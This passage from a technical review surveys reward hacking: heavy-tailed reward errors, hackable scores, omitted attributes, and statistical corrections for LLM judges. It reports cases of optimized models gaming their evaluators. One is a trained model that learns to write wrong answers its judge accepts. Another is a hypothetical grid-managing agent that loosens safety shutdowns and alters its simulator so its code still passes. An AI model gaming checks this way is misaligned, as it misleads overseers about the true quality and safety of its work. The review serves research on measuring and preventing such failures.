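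Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing answers, and any coverage level $C^*$ of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are cases in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C^*}$. The guarantee for the pessimistic rule above is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible. Best-of-n can match the best guarantee only if the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is bounded on every output, not just on average, and the developer chooses $n$ well.

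InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, also draws many answers but accepts or rejects them in a way that applies a chi-squared penalty. On GSM8K, as the number of draws grew, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy under the pessimistic method did not decline. The pessimistic method's average score stopped rising at a level set by the strength of the penalty. The developer still has to choose that strength, and the right value depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which the developer cannot determine from the scores alone.

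## Conditions under which no bound holds

Each guarantee on the principal's loss depends on an assumption about the score's errors. If that assumption is false, a developer can follow the method exactly and still report gains that the principal never receives.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL limit on inflation applies only if large errors are about as rare as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose every output is worth the same to the principal, and the reference policy produces outputs whose scores have errors of $V$ = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each with probability $V^{-2}$. An error of 10 then occurs once in 100 outputs and an error of 1,000,000 once in a trillion. Almost 99 percent of outputs have accurate scores, and the average error is only 0.11.

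Now suppose that training raises the probability of the output with an error of 1,000,000 from $q = 10^{-12}$ to $\alpha = 0.52$ percent, and shrinks all the others in proportion. The divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} \approx 0.116 - 0.005 = 0.11 \text{ nats}$$

This is a smaller change than best-of-two can make, yet the average score rises by about 5,200 and the true reward does not change. Exploiting rarer outputs with larger errors takes an even smaller change. The table shows how large a change is needed to raise the average score by 1,000.

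| Error of the favored output | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 |

A score is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for every heavy-tailed score, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The chi-squared bound does not help in the example, because it requires finite variance and the errors there have infinite variance.

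Light tails behave differently because the term $\alpha\log(1/q)$ makes up most of the divergence. If an error of $V$ has probability $V^{-2}$, then $\log(1/q)$ is $2\log V$, which is only 28 for an error of a million. If the probability is instead about $e^{-V}$, then $\log(1/q)$ is about $V$, and the same change would require a divergence of about 5,200 nats instead of 0.11. A limit on the divergence therefore limits the inflation when tails are light.

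The theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still raise true reward. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score only by finding larger errors or giving up quality. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap can be harmful if the true reward has heavy tails too. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

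Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one based on Pythia-1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one in 1 percent of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

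These results suggest that the errors also have light tails, though the researchers measured scores rather than errors, and no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Suppose that true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1, and has a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward. But an output that scores above 6 is over a million times more likely to be an overrated one worth between −1 and 1 than one worth more than 6, so selecting for very high scores yields an average true reward of no more than about 1. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though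 reward models appear to have light tails.

### Scores that are safe for every policy

A developer might hope to avoid measuring errors altogether by finding a score that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score and a true reward *hackable* if two available policies exist for which

$$\hat J(\pi_1) < \hat J(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$$

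so that a change from the first to the second raises the score and lowers the true reward. They prove that if a developer allows all stochastic policies, a score is safe from this only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or gives every policy the same value.

Ranking individual answers correctly is not enough. For example, the three answers worth 2, 5 and 4 to the principal could score 1, 3 and 2, which puts them in the right order.

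| Policy | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the third answer | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| The second answer 55% of the time, the first 45% | 2.10 | 3.65 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the true reward by 0.35. The third answer's score is halfway between those of the other two, but the principal values it at two thirds of the way from the worse answer to the better one. For a single decision like this, the only safe scores are the true reward multiplied by a positive number, with or without an added constant.

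The proof relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its probabilities. Policies with equal scores therefore lie on a flat surface, as do policies with equal true rewards. If the two surfaces are tilted differently, some small change to the policy raises one quantity and lowers the other. Such a change exists in any region of policies with nonzero volume, so the result also covers nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

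More scores are safe when the set of policies is restricted, where "safe" means that a policy with a higher score is never worth less to the principal. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, a score that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe. A score that counts only the attic is not, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The first score stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise then scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

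Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set of policies has some safe score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by excluding sets in which all the policies lie on one line, such as policies that differ only in how often they choose A over B. A developer who picks among a few finished models has a finite set, but the theorem does not guarantee that the developer's own score is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the reference policy and the one that is best under the current score. It proves that under its conditions the score is safe for this pair, so true reward cannot fall if the score rises.

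The optimization method can also rule out harmful steps. Best-of-n and the ideal policy under a KL penalty both favor an answer more the higher it scores, so neither can lower the average true reward if the score ranks individual answers correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of a safe score too restrictive, which is one reason they based their own on correlation. Skalse and colleagues also call it arguably too strict, since it counts policies that training is unlikely to reach. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to find a solution to climate change that its score fails to reward.

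### Omitted attributes

A score can also leave out something the principal values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that compete for limited resources. The principal values all of them, but the score counts only some. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the system could otherwise raise its score by lowering one slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the score counts.

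Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The principal values their sum, neither can be negative, and resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the score counts only happiness and the world starts with 3 of each. A system that uses up spare resources before sacrificing beauty would follow this path:

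| Happiness (the score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty than the last. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would give up those 10 units to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would be −5.68. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can change indefinitely without making the state impossible or unacceptable.

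Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It holds in the example above, but if the world starts with 2 of each attribute, optimizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25 because beauty cannot fall below zero. The condition also excludes any principal for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get, though such a principal can still end up worse off. Neth proposes instead that optimization will eventually make things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets Neth's condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not.

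Including every attribute in the score is not enough if the weights are wrong. A score of $10x + y$ rises with both happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$), but its best state has 4.18 of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, for a total of 5.05. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a score that rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction is highest when satisfaction is at its minimum. The paper shows that such scores exist but does not show that they are likely.

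Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the principal can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which attributes the score mentions while the system holds the others fixed. Neth points out that this requires measuring the attributes the designer left out, and that designers often leave attributes out because nobody can measure them.

### Long tasks and large outcome spaces

A small error in the score can determine what a system does if the system can collect the mistaken credit at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies scores that give slight credit for things useful only as a means. Suppose a system can win a prize worth 1,000,000 once every billion steps, an average of 0.001 per step. If the score also gives 0.01 per step for holding a tool needed to win the prize, the system scores highest by holding the tool forever, and the principal gets nothing.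 The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it allows a loss of 0.02 per step, which is more than the 0.001 per step the principal could lose.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the principal's preferences a score must contain to be safe when a very capable agent maximizes it. Their agent learns how its environment works and then finds the policy with the highest score. The designer has to fix the score beforehand, without knowing which outcomes will be possible.

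Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. The designer lists some safe outcomes and scores them above all others. The agent produces a listed outcome if any is attainable. Otherwise it produces an unlisted one, which is safe only 1 percent of the time.

| Safe outcomes on the list | Chance of a safe result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
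| 1,000 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

For examples of this kind, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that any score must contain. If $p$ is the chance that an outcome is attainable, $v_0$ the share of outcomes that are safe and $v$ the required chance of a safe result, the score needs at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right] \text{ bits}$$

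A 50 percent chance of safety requires about 2,300 bits here, or about 2.3 billion bits if only one outcome in a billion is attainable. The general theorem has the same form.

The danger in this model comes from competence. A robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and stay down, whereas a highly capable robot that optimizes an arbitrary score could rearrange the world to raise that score. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they interpret catastrophe as the undoing of the benefits of past human activity. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then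 alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People and reward models don't assign values this way. An extension sorts outcomes into groups with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, but their argument assumes that either all outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. If a designer could define a broad group of safe outcomes, such as all those in which the grid keeps running and its safeguards stay in place, a capable agent could almost always attain one of them. The factor $1/p$ would then be close to 1.

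They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a score and a level of optimization that together do better than an agent with no information. The proof does not show a developer where to stop optimizing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a flawed objective is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, since one must also explain how the system could cause the harm and why safeguards would fail to contain it.

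### Why a small distance can still be dangerous

The earlier bounds can limit inflation for policies close to the reference policy, but distance does not show which of two policies is riskier. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0 to the principal. The score correctly gives the first and third outputs a 0 but gives the second a 1.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Inflation |
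|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The second policy is about 20 times as far from the reference policy as the third, but it moves away from the error, while the third moves toward it.

True reward can fall in the same way. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference policy gives a worthless answer half the time and the best answer, worth 0.9, 16 percent of the time. The worthless answer scores 0.9 and the best one scores 0.85. A policy that always gives the worthless answer is 0.69 nats from the reference, while one that always gives the best answer is 1.83 nats away. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow the worst policy and rule out the best. Even best-of-two, 0.17 nats from the reference, lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

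Wahi also shows that inflation is at most $M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$ when errors lie within a range of width $M$. In this example, the bound for best-of-two is 0.27 and the actual inflation is 0.23. The bound is correct and fairly tight, but it does not prevent the loss, because the error affects an answer that the reference policy already gives often. Limiting the length of prompt edits offers even less protection. A one-line instruction can change a model's behavior substantially, so such a limit does not control the divergence.

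### Evaluators that change with the policy

All the earlier bounds assume that the method of scoring stays the same from when its error is measured until optimization ends. Wahi distinguishes training against a fixed evaluator from *co-adaptation*, in which the evaluator changes in response to the policy or the other way around. This can happen when a developer retrains a reward model on new outputs, or when one team revises a judge's instructions while another revises the prompt of the model being judged.

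Suppose a judge scores the three answers at their true values of 2, 5 and 4. The measured error is zero, so the bounds allow no inflation for any policy. The developer then retrains the judge on the policy's recent outputs, and it now scores the answers 2, 5 and 7. A policy that follows the new scores switches from the second answer to the third, so its reported score rises from 5 to 7 while its true reward falls from 5 to 4. The bounds don't cover this inflation because they rely on the error measured before the judge was retrained.

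An intrinsic reward changes with every update, so an error estimate from the start of training is of little use for judging the score after collapse. Repairing a judge also makes earlier estimates out of date, even if the repair reduces its errors. The estimate can fail even with a fixed judge if the policy acts on its beliefs about that judge. A developer who changes the evaluator has to measure its errors again on outputs from the current policy, using a standard that did not change with the evaluator.

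## Correcting a score with a sample of true labels

A developer whose score has no useful error bound can still estimate its average error by having the principal or a trusted expert label some of the finished model's outputs. Labels are expensive, so the sample is usually small. If experts check 200 random answers and find 68 percent correct, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 6.5 percentage points either way. An LLM judge can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but its pass rate may be far from the true rate. Statisticians have developed several ways to combine the two sets of grades. All of them treat the expert labels as correct, so the experts' mistakes carry over into the corrected figure.

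### Sensitivity and specificity

The simplest case is a judge that passes or fails each answer. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it fails. If the model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for the accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

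Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.5 passes 80 percent of answers. The estimated accuracy is 0.30/0.45, or about 67 percent. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 63 of the 67 correct ones and 17 of the 33 wrong ones.

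This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 91 percent and underrates those above it. It also understates progress, because a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 4.5 points.

The developer has to estimate both rates from labeled answers, and this widens the interval. With $N$ judged answers, $n_0$ labeled answers that are wrong and $n_1$ that are right, the variance of the estimate is approximately

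$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}\right]$$

With $N$ = 10,000, the interval in the example would be 1.7 points either way if the developer knew both rates exactly. If the rates are estimated from 100 wrong and 100 right answers, it is about 10 points either way. Judging more answers would barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the labels.

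An interval of 10 points is wider than the 6.5 points that 200 random expert labels would give without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and judging is free, both must exceed about 85 percent for the correction to be worth using. At 90 percent, the correction beats the labels alone only for models with a true accuracy between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

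The correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, it brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones. The 95 percent intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average correction on the labeled sample. If $\tilde s$ is the judge's score for an output and $s$ the expert's, then

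$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ outputs that only the judge scored and the second covers the $n$ labeled ones. The scores can be grades on a scale as well as passes and fails.

Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 200 at random, and on these the judge is 12 points too generous. The estimate is 80 − 12 = 68 percent. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is

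$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.45^2}{200}} = \sqrt{0.000016 + 0.001013} = 0.032$$

so the 95 percent interval is about 6 points either way. A judge would produce corrections like these if it wrongly passed 17 percent of all outputs and wrongly failed 5 percent.

This is hardly better than the 6.5 points from the labels alone, and a worse judge would make the interval wider than 6.5 points. A refinement called PPI++ therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the expert labels, with a weight $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance. In the example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.53, which narrows the interval to 5.8 points. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 250 of them, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 50 more expert labels.

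The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and the expert's. With unlimited judged outputs, each expert label is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, where the gain is equivalent to having about 50% more labels, and considers a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.21. Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels, because the method is unreliable with so few.

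Many researchers instead check that a judge usually agrees with people and then analyze its raw scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is not enough. A judge that agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time can rate one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so its ranking is certain only for models more than 20 points apart. In one of their examples, every model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where the judge is wrong. The judge counts those extra correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse of the true order.

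In Arawjo's simulations, higher agreement on several common measures could accompany more false findings. Tests on raw scores from judges who graded on a scale were most likely to find a nonexistent difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

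### Labels from the optimized model

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average correction is the same for the labeled outputs as for the rest, which a random sample ensures. The older correction only requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same, so the labeled set may contain a different share of correct answers. Suppose the judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5, grades a labeled set in which half the answers are correct. It passes 72.5 percent of them, which overstates the share of correct answers by 22.5 points. If it passes 80 percent of the other outputs, subtracting 22.5 points gives 57.5 percent, while the sensitivity-specificity correction gives the right answer of 67 percent.

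Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can give badly wrong results, because the rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.

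| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared between models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| True difference | 4.8 points | |

Sharing the error rates made the wrong answer worse because the correction divides any mismatch by the sum of the rates minus 1, which is small here. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the sum of the rates for each model and treating every estimate with caution when that sum is near 1 or differs much between models.

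Training a model against a judge changes the judge's error rates even more. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The table applies the sensitivity-specificity correction to the results, using the judge's error rates from before training in both columns.

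| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Specificity | 35% | 9% |
| Accuracy estimated from the old error rates | 21% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |

The correction is nearly exact for the original model but wrong by 72 points for the trained one, which has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A fresh sample of 200 labels would show that the judge's score is now about 74 points too high, and prediction-powered inference would correct it to 20 percent, plus or minus about 6 points. The labels alone would give a slightly narrower interval, because the judge now passes nearly all answers, right or wrong, and its verdicts add almost no information.

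Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit. When the models reasoned, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was 9 to 13 points instead of 74. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, the judge's pass rate rose in only three of five runs. The size of the shift is therefore hard to predict, and a developer has to label the trained model's outputs to measure it.

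Other work finds that a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, describes a verifier whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers became stronger. The same verifier rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier accepted numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. The researchers then halved that range by accepting errors on only one side. This lowered the initial rate of false passes, but training went worse, and by the end the verifier passed nearly every wrong answer.

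Even a small change to the judge's prompt can shift its error rates. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a judge four worked examples and varied how many of them ended in "Yes". Human annotators accepted 56.5 percent of a fixed set of 200 answers. The judge accepted 55.5 percent when two of the four examples were "Yes" and 86 percent when three were. Using only one "Yes" example did not cause a comparable drop. After changing the prompt, the developer can keep the expert labels, since the answers haven't changed, but has to rerun the judge on those answers.

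### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues ask how many true labels a judge could save under ideal conditions. They prove that when scores are pass or fail and the labeled outputs are a random sample, no unbiased estimate is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Their main theorem shows that if the judge matches the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels, is at most one half. In that case the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed, however many outputs it grades.

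The limit has a short derivation. Let $b$ be the model's accuracy, and let $r$ be the share of correct answers among those that received a particular verdict. The part of the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is

$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{b(1-b)}$$

The larger of $r$ and $1-r$ is at least one half, so $r(1-r)$ is at least half of the smaller one. The average of the smaller one is the error rate of the best possible guess, given the verdict, about whether an answer is correct. A judge that is right no more often than $b$ cannot improve on guessing "correct" every time, and that guess is wrong at a rate of $1-b$. Therefore

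$$1-\rho^2 \ge \frac{\tfrac12(1-b)}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b} \ge \frac12$$

and a label is worth at most $2b$ labels. For example, suppose that the model and the judge are both right 80 percent of the time. The best such judge passes 60 percent of the answers, all of them correct, and fails the other 40 percent, half of which are correct. With this judge, 100 labels are worth 160.

Actual savings are usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found a savings factor below two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker. On MT-Bench, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some of the models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings a little.

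The theorem leaves some ways around the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each true label worth up to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit also applies only to unbiased estimates from uniform random samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) trades some bias for a more stable estimate. Its method estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the labeled data makes plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods. Estimating the rates separately for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident lowered it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest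 when labels were scarce.

### When judge bias can be identified

Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without any true labels. If a judge likes long answers, they add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate its size from the judge's own comparisons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about this term. Let $\theta_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short, and let $c$ be the judge's bonus for length. The probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

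$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

All these probabilities stay the same if we add any number $\delta$ to the quality of every long answer and subtract it from $c$. The table gives two explanations of the same verdicts.

| Answer | Quality if there is no length bias | Quality if long answers get a bonus of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P (short) | 0 | 0 |
| Q (long) | 1 | −0.5 |
| R (long) | 2 | 0.5 |

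In both cases the judge prefers Q to P 73 percent of the time and R to P 88 percent of the time, but Q is better than P under the first explanation and worse under the second. More comparisons do not help tell the two explanations apart. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that every value of $c$ fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias, by contrast, can be detected by reversing the order of a pair.

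Software that fits such a model still reports a single value for $c$, but it gets that value by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. The correction works well when that is true. On test sets in which the researchers had made length independent of quality, it raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B ranked in its top five from 50 to 82 percent. When longer answers really are better, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. In simulations, it began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. It improved rankings on LLMBar, whose worse answers are designed to be attractive, but made them worse on two more ordinary datasets, SummEval and Nectar. With a simulated judge that had no bias to correct, it lowered the share of the best answers found from 86 to 79 percent.

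Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. A developer can label a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With ten or more labeled answers, this test never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials, though the researchers say the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. A developer who controls how answers are written can instead show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so any preference must be due to length.

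How much a correction helps also depends on the judge. Among 15 judges, correction helped five cheap models that were competent but biased and made no difference to the strongest ones.

### Debiasing that hides real differences

Another common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the feature it overvalues. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this with citations, giving judges pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed sources. GPT-5.5 chose the one with sources 85.8 percent of the time on questions from HotpotQA, although the right verdict was a tie.

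Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference. The judges also remained at least 93 percent accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. A developer who ran only these two checks would conclude that the instructions had worked.

The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct, but the answer that cited sources omitted or weakened a reasoning step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The judges called more of these pairs ties as their instructions became stricter, and some called them ties even under instructions of ordinary strictness. A developer comparing two models with such a judge would see little difference between them, even if one reasoned more carefully.

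The judges could still recognize the better answer if the citations were removed first. Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite both answers without citations, keeping the reasoning and any gaps in it, and then judge the rewritten versions. With this method the judges chose the more complete answer 96.5 to 100 percent of the time, but it requires a second model call for every comparison.

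## Measures that do not depend on the learned objective

Expert labels can correct a judge's score, but experts cannot label everything. Developers can also use other checks, but each reveals an inflated score only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the learned objective.

In the earlier best-of-100 example, the selected answers score 3.55 on average but are worth 1.77. Suppose a second reward model, with errors of the same size, rates the selected answers. If its errors have a correlation $\rho$ with those of the original model, its average rating exceeds the true reward by $\rho$ times the inflation. The developer therefore sees a gap between the two scores of

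$$(1-\rho) \times \text{inflation}$$

| Error correlation | Original score | Second model's score | True reward | Share of inflation revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.55 | 3.37 | 1.77 | 10% |

### Held-out reward models

The easiest check is to score the policy with a second reward model that isn't used to train it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of the two. Both scores rose together at first, but later in training the held-out model gave the policy a lower score than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust.

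This method requires training a second reward model, and each model has less data. It detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data, but not errors that both halves contain. If the labelers tend to prefer confident answers, both reward models will learn that preference, and a policy that becomes overconfident will score well on both. Two reward models built on the same language model may also miss the same errors. A developer who repeatedly picks the training run with the highest held-out score is optimizing against the held-out model as well.

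### Corrections that create a new bias

A held-out score does not show how the answers have changed. Developers who find a fault, such as a preference for long answers, often adjust the reward to correct it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) that this correction can push a policy toward a different fault. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four training runs at each setting.

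| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU unchanged, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, where it has to write its own answers. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers higher because they seem more confident.

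A test for sycophancy showed no significant change in this experiment, but length and flattery can be linked. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favor flattery in some settings.

Benchmarks for reward models cannot reliably detect such a shift because they use a fixed set of answers. In the next table, a reward model overrates long answers and overconfident ones, and the developer subtracts 3 points from long answers.

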